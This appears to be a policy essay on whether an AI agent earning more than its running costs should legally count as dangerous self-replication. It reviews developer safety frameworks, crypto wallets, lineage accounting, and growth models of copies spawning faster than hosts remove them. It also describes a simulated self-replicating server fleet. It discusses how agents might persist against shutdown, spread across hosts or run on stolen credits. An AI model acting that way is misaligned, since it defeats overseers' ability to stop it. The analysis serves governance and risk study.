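# Net self-funding of AI agents as a legal threshold for dangerous replication

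## Self-funding agents and the legal problem of replication

An AI agent is net self-funding when the money it earns covers the cost of running it over a stated period. Some agents can now receive payments and spend them on the computing that keeps them running. This suggests a rule for lawmakers, the break-even test, which treats an agent as dangerously self-replicating once it earns more than it pays for its model, server and accounts. The reasoning is that an agent that covers its own costs can keep running after people stop paying for it, and can spend any surplus on copies of itself, which may then do the same.

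### What keeps an agent running

An agent is an AI model working in a loop with tools, so that it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The model only turns input text into output text. The software around it supplies a goal, then repeatedly carries out the action the model proposes, such as opening a page, running code or sending a message, and feeds back the result. Each pass through the loop requires inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. Providers usually charge for inference by the amount of text processed. An instance is one running agent with its own memory, funds and task, and thousands of instances can use the same model at once.

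Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops. It needs a model, which it can reach by buying inference from an AI company or by running a freely downloadable model on rented hardware. It needs a host, a computer that stores its memory and keeps it running. It also needs an email address, a profile on a freelance marketplace, and a login with the model provider. All of these cost money, directly or indirectly, and losing any one of them can halt the agent. The provider may cancel the login, the hosting company may delete the server, or the marketplace may ban the profile.

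Usually a sponsor, the person or organisation that pays the bills, supplies everything on this list. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on AI systems that might sustain themselves without human help, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call agents that depend on a sponsor "sponsor-bound". They regard ending one as trivial, since someone can shut down the process or revoke the credentials.

The simplest way for an agent to spend money is through its sponsor's account. The sponsor gives the agent a card number or a login, perhaps with a spending limit, and customers pay the sponsor for the agent's work. An agent cannot easily open its own account. In *The Agent Economy*, which proposes a financial system that agents could take part in directly, Xu (2026) points out that banks require government-issued identification and card networks require a registered business with a tax number, and an agent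 has neither. Somebody could form a company to hold the agent's money, but the company would still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. Cards are also poorly suited to the small purchases an agent might make. Xu puts the minimum fee on a card payment at $0.30 and imagines an agent paying $0.001 for a single inference, so the fee would be 300 times the price of the inference.

A cryptocurrency wallet does not require a bank. It consists of two very long numbers: a public key, which identifies the wallet so that others can send funds to it, and a private key, which produces the signature that the network requires before funds can leave. A program can generate both keys instantly and for free, and nobody checks who generated them. Anything that has the private key can then spend the balance. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, among the sellers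 of inference that accept cryptocurrency, and they describe a growing number of cloud services that accept it for computing and storage. New payment standards such as Google's AP2 could let software authorise a purchase without a person clicking anything.

Without special hardware, an agent that holds the key to a wallet may in practice share control of it with its host. The key has to be stored on some computer, and whoever operates that computer can normally read it, copy it and empty the wallet. Xu's solution is hardware called a "trusted execution environment", which isolates part of a processor and can prove both which code ran there and that the keys stayed inside. The ability to spend the money also doesn't determine who owns it. Agents have no legal personality, so a court would presumably look for a human owner.

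Qu and colleagues describe three ways to arrange wallets when an agent makes copies. Each copy may have an independent wallet and keep what it earns. All the copies may draw on one wallet that the developer set up. Or each copy may keep a private wallet for its running costs and pass part of any surplus to a wallet shared with the developer. The researchers expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear early, because developers have an incentive to build them. But a developer who can withdraw the money from a common wallet can cut off funding to every copy that depends on it, however profitable the copies are. Two groups of agents could therefore be equally profitable but differ in whether anyone can cut off their funds.

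Qu and colleagues state clearly that even a fully independent wallet removes only one way of stopping an agent, which is refusing to pay for it. An agent that can fund itself but depends on one host or one identity-checked account stops running when that host or account is shut down, however much money it has.

### Why copying alone is a poor target

A law against runaway agents that banned any AI system from starting a copy of itself would also cover a lot of ordinary computing. Online services use software to add servers when traffic rises and remove them when it falls, so a firm might have forty instances of its customer-service agent running at noon and three in the middle of the night. A coding agent may split a large job among several new instances of itself and close them when the job is done. Restarting an agent after a crash or moving it to another data centre also creates a new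 instance. In all these cases, a sponsor pays for the copies and can shut them down.

An exemption for authorised copying does not help much, because authorisation is a poor guide to danger. With one line of configuration, a sponsor can authorise as many copies as the agent can afford, and someone who intended to release an agent and abandon it would do exactly that. A faulty script that starts five thousand instances overnight has clearly exceeded its authority, but the result is usually just a large bill.

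Qu and colleagues draw the line elsewhere, distinguishing "reproduction" from "mere scaling". In reproduction, each new instance runs independently and can earn, adapt and make further copies. Survival then becomes a property of the lineage, meaning the original agent and all its descendants, so shutting down any one member achieves little. This definition better describes what people fear, but it is awkward to put in a statute because it depends on whether an instance is independent and what it can do. An inspector looking at two servers running the same software could not easily tell which was spare capacity for busy periods and which could start a new lineage.

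A legal definition of dangerous replication needs some mark of danger beyond copying itself, such as the number of copies, evidence that the agent evades shutdown, or harm already done. Net self-funding has some advantages over these criteria. Payments tend to leave records, comparing income with costs appears to give a definite answer, and that answer bears on the important question of whether the agent still needs a sponsor. But the test could also cover ordinary commercial use, since a firm running forty customer-service instances hopes they earn more than they cost.

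### Resource clauses in the developers' frameworks

AI developers linked replication to resources in their safety frameworks before the question of a break-even statute came up. In these documents, developers commit to extra precautions once their models reach certain capabilities.

The *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind first issued in May 2024, came closest to a net self-funding threshold. It defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose heightened risk without added safeguards. A model reached autonomy level 1 if it could expand its effective capacity in the world by autonomously acquiring resources and "using them to run and sustain ...". Google reasoned that such a model could scale up harmful activity "without being hindered by resource constraints", and that this activity might be especially hard to contain if well-equipped bad actors supported it.

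Google's description mentions resources, copies and rent, but not profit. A model that could pay the rent with a stolen card or a gift would meet it as well as one that could earn the money. The level also concerned what a model was capable of doing, whereas the break-even test is based on what a particular agent has earned and spent. A developer can test for a capability before release but can only observe a surplus afterwards.

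Google later dropped the autonomy level. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, has capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. It also has a level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when it can discover enough about its own deployment, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. None of the levels depends on acquiring resources or renting hardware. The framework mentions that a model might copy itself out of the company's systems only as another reason for good security.

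OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a model's ability to sustain itself, copy itself, resist being shut down, "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations", and commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An agent that did lawful freelance work and spent the proceeds on copies of itself would meet the resource condition but fall outside the definition.

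OpenAI also gave this capability a lower status than biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which are "Tracked Categories" with thresholds and required safeguards. Autonomous replication is a "Research Category", because OpenAI judged that its threat models were not yet mature enough, and the only response listed for it is to convert it into a Tracked Category. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog commentary on the document, thought this was clearly a mistake. He cited RepliBench, a new set of tests for replication abilities, as evidence that models were already close, and he argued that a policy of defending only against attacks one can describe in detail is doomed. His argument also counts against the break-even test, because the test covers only one carefully described route to replication.

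The 2025 definition may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is revising the framework after one of its models, Astra, neared the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the document dates to 2023, and the company's models are now approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there.

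Resource acquisition also appears in a document closer to actual law, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, and its examples for the highest include a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is OpenAI's wording rather than a legislature's, and the company describes most of these tiers as exploratory. Under this example, a model belongs in the top tier if it can keep gathering resources while people are trying to stop it. An agent's accounts would not show whether it could do that, even if they were in surplus.

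These clauses are respectable precursors to the break-even test but give it little direct support. In each, gathering resources is one element among several, and none compares income with costs. The test relies on that element alone and narrows it from acquiring resources to earning them.

### Programs that pay their own way

The idea of a self-funding program is older than today's language models. Around 2011, Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, sketched one called StorJ, which would sell a service and use the revenue to pay for its own hosting.

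More recent attempts give a language model control of the wallet. Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages both a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, as an early example, and ElizaOS as one of the software frameworks that made such agents popular. Spore.fun went further and set up a shared environment in which agents with wallets could compete, evolve and reproduce. Qu and colleagues consider most of these agents economically fragile because they depend on a single source of income, typically issuing "meme coins" (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes), and a change in one platform's policy could put them out of business. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that was self-sovereign in their full sense.

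Their full definition has four levels. At level 1, an agent has tools and a sponsor. At level 2, it can hold and spend funds, and its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs, which is roughly the break-even condition. At level 3, it can also set up new instances of itself and continue through them when a host shuts one down. At level 4, it can also revise its own strategies and code as conditions change. Under this scheme, an agent that breaks even still needs further abilities before it can replicate in any way that matters. A law that took effect at level 2 would therefore serve as an early warning, but it would also cover some agents that never reach level 3.

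Xu considers an agent that depends on human intermediaries to be still a tool. The purpose of Xu's design is to end that dependence by having agents maintain themselves, buying computing and energy with what they earn. Qu and colleagues describe nearly the same loop as a risk that calls for governance in advance. A break-even statute would therefore restrict something that some people are openly trying to build, partly for profit and partly, Qu and colleagues suggest, as an open-ended experiment in the spirit of early Bitcoin.

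### Is covering one's own costs the decisive line?

Legislators have so far focused more on the threats AI systems pose than on their finances. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill of 2026, would let the authorities order the shutdown of AI systems that they deem a significant threat to public safety, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI flags critical cybersecurity risk in AI model* (2026). As described there, this power does not depend on a system's finances. The break-even test is best treated as a proposal that has to be justified on its merits.

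For net self-funding to work as a legal threshold for dangerous replication, an agent that covers its costs must be appreciably harder to stop than one with a sponsor, even though hosts and model providers can still cut it off. The agent's surplus must also fund copies in practice, though it might instead accumulate or go to a developer. Finally, agents below the threshold must be much safer than those above it, which is perhaps the hardest condition to accept. An admirer could put a million dollars into an agent's wallet and disappear. Even if the agent never earned a cent, and so stayed below the threshold, it could keep buying servers for its copies until the money ran out.

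## What net self-funding means

Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as a formula, with revenue and costs measured over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

### The terms of the formula

R is the agent's total revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week. E[R] is its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent with a one in twenty chance each day of winning a $100 prize has an expected revenue of $5 a day, although on most days it earns nothing. Expected revenue suits researchers who want to know whether an agent could last. A regulator would have to estimate it using only the payment records.

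The other side of the calculation has five costs. C_inf is the cost of inference, including rent for any processors that run the model. C_tool is the cost of outside services, such as a paid search engine or image generator. C_cloud is rent for servers and storage. C_tx covers cryptocurrency transaction fees. C_retry is money wasted on failures, such as when an agent misreads an order and has to redo the work.

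These categories overlap. Qu and colleagues put model calls under inference but also list "LLM APIs", which are paid connections to language models, under tools, so the same bill could go in either place. Retries are a bigger problem, because providers charge for failed calls too, so the inference bill already includes them. A separate retry term is useful in a forecast, where someone might otherwise multiply the price of one successful attempt by the number of jobs. In accounts based on actual bills, it would count the failed calls twice unless someone first subtracted them from the inference line.

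The formula has no separate term for accounts, although an agent may have to pay for a marketplace membership, a web domain or a replacement for a lost login. These costs matter because an agent can lose its revenue when an account is banned. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a blog post by samiopenlife written in the voice of an AI agent, describes losing accounts on two writing platforms, neither of which gave a reason. The story is unverified, but it illustrates why it is worth adding a sixth term, C_acct, for the cost of opening, keeping and replacing accounts.

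Suppose the agent that writes product descriptions for online shops has the following daily accounts. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Amount per day |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.00 |
| Inference | $2.50 |
| Hosting | $1.00 |
| Tools | $0.20 |
| Accounts and transaction fees | $0.20 |
| Retries (not included in inference above) | $0.10 |
| Total cost | $4.00 |
| Surplus | $1.00 |

This agent is net self-funding by a small margin. Either a 20% fall in revenue or a 40% rise in the price of inference would wipe out the surplus. The March 2026 version of the paper by Qu and colleagues gives an example with a wider margin, in which an agent earns $5 from work such as designing posters and pays $0.75 in running costs. Its costs could rise more than sixfold before it made a loss.

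An agent may also be able to cut its costs. Conway Research's *Automaton*, a published software project for agents that pay for their own computing, switches to a cheaper model when the agent's balance runs low. If the agent in the table halved its inference bill this way, it would cost $2.75 a day to run and could break even on much lower revenue, provided customers still accepted its work. Whether an agent passes the test therefore depends partly on how it chooses to run.

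### Self-funding is the second of four levels

In Qu and colleagues' scheme, Level 1 is the ordinary sponsored agent. A Level 2 agent must satisfy the formula and also control its funds. It still depends on a host or an identity-checked account, which Qu and colleagues call the "choke point" of the level. If the agent in the table saved its surplus for a year, it would have $365, but if its host then deleted the server, there would be no running program to spend the money.

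At level 3, an agent continues on a new server by transferring its keys, policies and memory there. Qu and colleagues say that to persist, a lineage must bring new instances online faster than other people take them down. If a lineage of 100 instances starts eight new ones a day while hosts close ten, it will be gone in fifty days, even if every instance is profitable. Money matters at this level because an agent needs enough savings to pay for a copy, but having a surplus doesn't by itself determine how quickly the agent can turn it into copies.

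A level 4 agent proposes a change to itself, tests it, puts it into use, and reverses it if performance gets worse. Qu and colleagues call the result "launch-and-detach" because the agent can continue regardless of what its developer later intends.

The levels are cumulative, but I doubt that agents must acquire the abilities in this order.

An agent running on stolen cloud credits could move between servers and copy itself without earning anything. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an earlier study of what agents can do unaided, lists similar abilities in its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation: the agent can make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install itself on new systems, and change approach when a strategy fails. The definition counts both cybercrime and freelance work as ways of making money, and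 it does not require income to exceed costs.

### Cases that look like self-funding

Suppose a company owns the agent that writes product descriptions. Customers pay the company, which pays the agent's bills and keeps the remaining dollar. The figures are the same as in the table, so the formula holds, but the agent is a profitable AI product. The company is its sponsor and can stop paying its bills at any time. The agent also fails the other condition for level 2 because it controls no money.

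An agent living on an endowment can keep running without being net self-funding, because net self-funding depends on the difference between revenue and cost, while immediate survival depends on the agent's balance. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency designed around agents' computing costs, calculates tomorrow's balance as today's balance plus revenue minus operating cost. An agent with $1,000, no revenue and costs of $4 a day can therefore run for 250 days, even though it fails the break-even test every day. A self-funding agent with only $2 in its wallet could stop after a single day without customers.

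Software that checks only an agent's balance cannot distinguish money the agent earned from money it was given. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built a small neural-network agent on a test blockchain and charged it a fee at each step. The agent can continue only while its balance is above zero, but it does not yet earn anything to replenish it. Conway Research also designed its agents to stop when their money runs out, and presents honest work as their only way to survive. However, its software includes a command that lets the creator add funds, so an agent that has run for months may have been funded by its customers or by its creator.

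A wallet does not make an agent self-funding, because an agent can have a wallet and no customers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, lists the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous as a misconception. It distinguishes an agent's ability to act on its own perception and learning from its ability to resist tampering and shutdown. A wallet improves neither. It automates payments, so that a person doesn't have to approve each one, but conventional payment systems can do that too.

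Finally, a self-funding agent is very different from an AI economy that needs no humans. The agent in the table needs no sponsor, but it may still depend on human customers, a host run by humans and a model provider with thousands of employees. Even a program designed to replicate may depend on human buyers. Suzuki describes one, by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, that pays for its copies by selling digital collectibles to people.

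*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, and argues that such an economy may always need some connection to the human one to have value. Simple bookkeeping supports this. If two agents pay each other $5 a day, each has $5 in daily revenue, but together they have gained no money to pay an outside host. Someone outside the pair has to buy something from them, or the host has to accept payment in something they can produce.

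### Who controls the surplus

The formula doesn't account for who can spend the surplus, which is often the difference between a profitable product and an independent agent. If the agent in the table keeps its dollar each day, after a year it can cover its costs for 91 days without revenue. An agent whose owner withdraws the dollar daily has no reserve and will need the owner's help as soon as its revenue falls below its costs.

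Many arrangements fall between these two. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that shares its surplus with its developer but starts paying only once its private balance passes a set threshold. With a $100 threshold, the agent could save enough to cover 25 days of running costs before paying anything. This lets the developer make a profit without endangering the agent's operation.

A share of revenue, unlike a share of surplus, can make an agent lose money. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of technical standards for agents on blockchains, describes one that gives holders of a digital token a fraction of an agent's operating revenue. If holders receive 30%, they take $1.50 of the $5, leaving the agent $3.50 to pay costs of $4.00. The agent still satisfies the formula, because its revenue and running costs have not changed, but it loses 50 cents a day. A regulator could avoid this result by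 treating the payout as a cost, though it is debatable whether payments to investors count as running costs.

The same review describes standards that represent an agent as a tradable token and let that token hold assets. *Toward Web 4.0* treats the ability to hold assets as effectively giving agents their own wallets. That seems overstated if a person can own the token, since a buyer might acquire both the agent and its savings.

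Rules set in advance can also control an agent's money. Xu suggests using smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) to allocate fixed percentages of the agent's income to different expenses, keep a minimum reserve, and reinvest any surplus. The agent and its developer may then both be unable to divert the money from day to day. Whoever can change the rules has control, though there may be no such person.

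The useful test for a break-even law is whether someone can take the agent's surplus, or stop the agent from spending it on computing, without the agent's cooperation. The name on the wallet does not determine this. Suzuki tied his agent's identity to a cryptographic key so that nobody could substitute a different network unnoticed, but he acknowledges that an operator who runs the agent on a single host can still halt or seize it.

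### One instance, one lineage or one operator

Once an agent copies itself, a lawmaker has to decide whose revenue and costs to add together. Conway Research describes a parent agent that sets up a new server for a child agent, puts money in the child's wallet, writes its initial instructions and lets it run. The child must then cover its own costs.

Suppose the agent from the earlier table pays its child $1 a day. The child has the same running costs but earns only $3 from customers.

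| Amount per day | Parent | Child | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | $5.00 | $3.00 | $8.00 |
| Payment from parent to child | −$1.00 | +$1.00 | $0.00 |
| Running costs | −$4.00 | −$4.00 | −$8.00 |
| Result | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The payment is a cost to the parent and income for the child, so it cancels out in the lineage's total. Without the payment, the parent would have a surplus of $1 and the child a loss of $1, and the lineage would still break even.

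Separate ledgers are therefore easy to distort. A parent with enough savings could make a child with no customers appear self-funding by paying it $4 a day for worthless services. Payments can also hide an agent's success by moving its surplus elsewhere. But if each payment appears once as a cost and once as income, the results of all the instances add up to the result of the lineage, so a lineage in surplus must contain at least one instance in surplus. That instance might do nothing except hold money, however, while the ones making copies all report losses.

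The lineage is the more natural unit for a law about replication, since a lineage may survive when a host shuts down one of its members. Xu's proposal that agents hire specialised sub-agents also supports using the lineage. If the sub-agents are copies of the agent that hires them, their wages are internal transfers, and only payments to outsiders are a cost to the lineage.

Adding together income and costs across the lineage can still give the wrong answer. For example, a parent might have a surplus of $1 a day while its three children each lose $1, all with separate wallets and no payments between them. The lineage loses $2 a day and fails the test. Once the children have spent their starting money, they stop, and the lineage passes because only the parent is left, although the parent could support itself all along. A better rule would exclude payments within the lineage and check whether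 any instance or group of instances covers its costs with money from outside.

A third possibility is to combine the accounts of everything one operator runs. This would expose a sponsor who paid an agent's hosting bill from another account. But it would also mix the agent's results with those of unrelated projects, so a self-funding agent could go unnoticed in a company that was losing money overall. And an agent that its developer has released and abandoned may have no operator to inspect. The operator's records are best used to check for hidden subsidies, while the test itself is applied to the lineage and to any part of it that could survive alone.

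## Is break-even the point where an agent becomes dangerous?

The case for treating break-even as the legal threshold rests on four premises:

1. A sponsor who can stop paying for an agent can stop the agent.
2. At break-even, the sponsor loses that power.
3. An agent with a surplus can buy copies of itself, and the copies can do the same, so their number compounds.
4. A lineage that earns less than it costs dies out.

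The argument depends on all of these assumptions. If surpluses did not turn into copies, a self-funding agent would be a single persistent program that a host could delete. If lineages could thrive while losing money, the test would miss some of the agents that lawmakers want to catch.

### Can a sponsor stop an agent by refusing to pay?

Cutting off a sponsor's money usually stops an agent that depends on it, though often with a delay. The agent from the previous section, for example, writes product descriptions and costs $4 a day to run. If its sponsor pays for each day's computing by card, cancelling the card stops the agent almost immediately. But if the sponsor has paid for a server until the end of the month and bought inference credit in advance, the agent can use up both. A sponsor who put money in a wallet that only the agent controls can refuse to add more, but can't take back what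 is already there.

Sponsors may also not know that they are paying. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with other organisations' agents, describes a "shadow population" of instances that an organisation believes it has decommissioned but that keep using resources without oversight. A company that pays one large cloud bill automatically each month could fund such agents for a long time, even if they earned nothing.

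Other sponsors may knowingly keep an agent running. Qu and colleagues consider the objection that developers would have no reason to build agents they cannot control. They reply that the main risks to a deployed agent come from platforms, which can suspend its accounts or change their policies, so an agent that depends less on any one platform may earn its developer more. Curiosity or the hope of later profit could also persuade someone to keep paying for an agent that loses money. A loss of $1 a day comes to $365 a year, which plenty of people would spend on a favourite project.

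The premise is therefore right that sponsors can stop paying, but the law depends on whether they will. The premise still has some force because a court can order an identifiable sponsor to stop paying and punish one who refuses, whereas no such order would work against an agent that funds itself. But finding the sponsor is difficult, and the agent's profits and losses help little with that.

### What the sponsor loses at break-even

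If the sponsor withdraws, the agent's runway is its savings divided by its daily loss. With $100 in savings and costs of $4 a day, the runway depends on revenue as follows.

| Daily revenue | Days until the savings run out |
|---|---|
| $0 | 25 |
| $2.00 | 50 |
| $3.00 | 100 |
| $3.60 | 250 |
| $3.90 | 1,000 |
| $4.00 | No limit |

At $4 a day the agent's runway becomes unlimited, but the sponsor's power fades long before earnings reach that level. An agent earning $3.90 a day fails the break-even test, yet it could keep running for more than two and a half years after its sponsor left. It might also start to economise once nobody was subsidising it. If it then saved ten cents a day by switching to a cheaper model, losing its sponsor would have led it to break even.

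Hosts, model providers and marketplaces also have their own ways of stopping an agent, which work just as well after it breaks even. For example, if a marketplace bans the agent's profile, the agent's revenue falls to zero, and with $100 in savings it has 25 days to find other work.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread itself across several providers and countries, and that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That may be true of an agent that can move, but the ability to move is separate from solvency. A profitable agent with one server is easier to stop than a loss-making agent with a year's savings and servers at ten hosts.

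Allen and colleagues define "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" as agents that nobody can shut down. Their definition does not mention income, and a cryptocurrency wallet is optional. They report that existing models can create a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine, but fall short of replicating from start to finish and struggle particularly with identity verification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, also found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing. It found that only laboratory demonstrations had shown any ability to persist against shutdown.

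Identity checks may not hold for long. The same report notes that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. But while the checks hold, an agent that can easily afford a server may be unable to rent one.

### How quickly a surplus turns into copies

Suppose each copy in a lineage earns r dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, and the lineage spends its entire surplus on new copies. Each new copy has a one-off spawning cost of s dollars. Every existing copy then pays for (r − c)/s new ones per day. Meanwhile, hosts, platforms and authorities shut down a fraction m of the copies each day. The daily growth rate, g, is the difference between the two:

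g = (r − c)/s − m

The agent from the previous section earns $5 a day and costs $4 a day to run. Suppose a new copy costs $30 and 1% of copies are removed each day (both figures are invented). Each agent's $1 daily surplus covers one-thirtieth of a copy, so the lineage grows by 3.33% a day before removals and 2.33% after them. It doubles in about 30 days. If these rates held for a year, one agent would become about 4,500.

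At exact break-even, the lineage has no money for new copies, but hosts still remove 1% of the existing ones every day. The lineage therefore shrinks by 1% a day. To hold its numbers steady, it has to earn enough to replace its losses. Setting g to zero gives the revenue this requires:

r = c + m × s = $4.00 + 0.01 × $30 = $4.30

Growth starts above $4.30, not $4.

| Revenue per copy per day | Daily growth | Result |
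|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | −1.0% | Halves in 69 days |
| $4.15 | −0.5% | Halves in 138 days |
| $4.30 | 0% | Steady |
| $4.60 | 1.0% | Doubles in 70 days |
| $5.00 | 2.33% | Doubles in 30 days |
| $6.00 | 5.67% | Doubles in 13 days |

A copy with a 1% chance of removal each day runs for 100 days on average, so it needs the extra 30 cents a day to save the $30 that its replacement will cost.

The gap between break-even and the growth threshold therefore depends on the removal rate and the spawning cost. If hosts removed 5% of copies a day, growth would start at $5.50. If copies cost $300 to set up, it would start at $7. Authorities can thus stop a profitable lineage from growing without reducing its revenue, either by finding copies faster or by making new ones more expensive. Identity checks make new copies more expensive. If nine in ten attempts to open an account fail, and each failure wastes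 the full $30, one working copy costs $300.

One of the formula's generous assumptions is that each copy contributes a thirtieth of a new copy every day, which makes sense only if the lineage pools its money. A copy with its own wallet must save for 30 days before it can fund a new one, and at a 1% daily removal rate only 74% of copies last that long. If a removed copy's savings are lost with its server, the lineage grows by 48% every 30 days instead of doubling, and its growth threshold rises to about $4.43.

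The formula also holds only if the whole surplus is spent on copies. An agent has no reason to do this unless its instructions or its developer's plans call for it. If the developer took half of the $1 surplus, the lineage would need about 104 days to double. If the developer took more than 70 cents, the lineage would shrink, even though every copy would pass the break-even test by $1. Compounding is possible above break-even, but whether it happens depends on who controls the surplus.

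### Competition among copies

Copies of the same agent sell the same service, so they may compete for the same customers. Suppose those customers will spend at most $500 a day. Up to 100 copies can then earn $5 a day each, and a lineage that starts with one copy reaches 100 in about 200 days. After that, each new copy reduces what the others earn. Growth stops at 116 copies, when each earns about $4.30 a day.

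At that point, every copy is still net self-funding. Together the copies have a surplus of about $36 a day, and they spend nearly all of it replacing the roughly one copy that hosts remove each day. If hosts stopped removing copies, the lineage would grow slowly to 125, where revenue would equal cost. Competition therefore pushes a growing lineage down towards break-even. An agent found just above the threshold might belong to a lineage that has just started growing or to one that has already filled its market.

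Larger populations of agents might also grow more easily. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses an equation with the same structure, additions minus losses, but lets the chance of adding members rise as the population gets larger and its members collaborate. This creates a critical population size, a pattern ecologists call the strong Allee effect. In one illustration, a population of 16 declines while one of more than about 463 grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable.

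Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a toy model rather than a prediction, and assume resources do not become scarce. Their equation also contains no prices. But something similar could apply to earning money, for example if copies shared what they had learned about finding clients. A lineage might then lose money until it reached a critical size, and the first few copies' accounts would not reveal that it could later become profitable. A sponsor could cover the early losses until the lineage passed that size.

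### Spawning against takedown

Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence is that a lineage must spawn copies faster than they are taken down. In the growth model, the spawning rate is (r − c)/s per copy and the takedown rate is m, so the condition holds exactly when revenue is greater than c + m × s. A lineage that meets it while paying for its copies out of current income must therefore have passed break-even. But a lineage can pass break-even without meeting the condition, as one earning $4.15 a day per copy does.

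However, their condition compares two rates and does not depend on where the money comes from. A lineage could meet it for a while with savings, gifts or free computing.

Researchers can also study this race without giving agents any money. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, describes a test in which agents must keep a service running as demand changes. An automated process periodically scales the service down to reclaim resources, and the researchers check whether the agents replicate themselves under this threat. Such a test could help estimate how quickly an agent can set up copies. The break-even test covers only finances, which matter little if an agent can pay for a new server but cannot get a working copy onto it.

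### A simulated fleet of self-replicating servers

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a program that pays its rent and spends its spare money on copies. It follows fixed rules and contains no language model. Each copy, or node, is a rented server with a Bitcoin wallet, and it shares freely licensed videos over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Every twelve hours, the node checks its finances:

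- If it has less than two days of runway left, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest node it can find and lets its lease expire.
- If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
- If it could pay for a child and still have enough runway afterwards, it creates one.
- Otherwise, it does nothing.

An inherited setting called "caution" determines how much runway a node needs before it creates a child. At the starting value, a parent must have 90 days left after paying for the child. The parent buys the child a 30-day lease and gives it 40% of the Bitcoin that remains. Dogariu and Pouwelse calculate that, under these rules, a node with no income will keep creating children as long as it has at least 160 days of runway. Rent is €98 per 30 days, so 160 days costs about €523. The rule depends on what the node owns rather than what it earns, so a node can meet it with a gift of €523.

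Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the node software on a single computer, using a private Bitcoin network and a stand-in for the server rental marketplace. They compressed each simulated day into about 22 seconds. This let them watch months of nodes starting up and shutting down without paying for real servers.

In one run, the first node started with €10,000 and no income. At €3.27 a day, ignoring transaction fees, that buys about 3,060 node-days (one node-day is one server running for one day), enough to run a single server for more than eight years. Copying used up the money much sooner. The fleet grew to 33 nodes in the first 25 days and stayed near that number until day 48. The last node expired on day 153. This fits the budget, since 33 nodes running for an average of about 93 days also use roughly 3,060 node-days.

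In the other run, the nodes received simulated income most of the time. The fleet grew from one node to about 70 in the first 60 days, doubling roughly every ten days. It then varied between about 40 and 80 nodes for the rest of the 510-day run. The whole run had 268 births and 190 deaths.

The fleet levelled off because Dogariu and Pouwelse controlled its income. Their computer could reliably handle only about 60 nodes, so they suspended all income when the fleet reached 60 and restored it when the number fell to 40. The run ended when the computer crashed. We therefore can't tell from this run how large such a fleet would grow if left alone.

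Income was also very high, at up to ten times the rent, partly to make up for lost payments. The private Bitcoin network dropped about half of all transactions, and the income source sent each payment only once because retrying would have slowed the network down. Paying about twice the rent would have covered this loss, but Dogariu and Pouwelse also wanted a surplus for growth. Even after the losses, the nodes received roughly four or five times their rent on average.

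The fleet thus alternated between a very large surplus and no income, and was never near break-even for long. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that such a fleet can sustain itself when its income covers the rent. The arithmetic is plausible, but a run with income at several times the rent cannot confirm it or show where growth begins. The total payout also rose with the number of nodes, so copies did not compete for customers. Nobody took any servers down, and nodes stopped only when their leases expired, so the run omits the removal rate that accounts for the difference between $4.00 and $4.30 in the growth model.

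Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge most of this. They say the run tests whether the machinery works under favourable conditions and leaves the revenue model for later. Real customers could be hard to find, since Dogariu and Pouwelse put the cost of storage on the fleet at €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the commercial rate. It would mainly suit people whose files other services might take down.

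The results give some support to the idea that surpluses turn into copies. Roughly 160 of the 270 nodes in the income run lasted less than 80 days, but a few rich nodes kept producing children and replaced the rest. A lineage can therefore grow even if most of its members would individually fail a break-even test.

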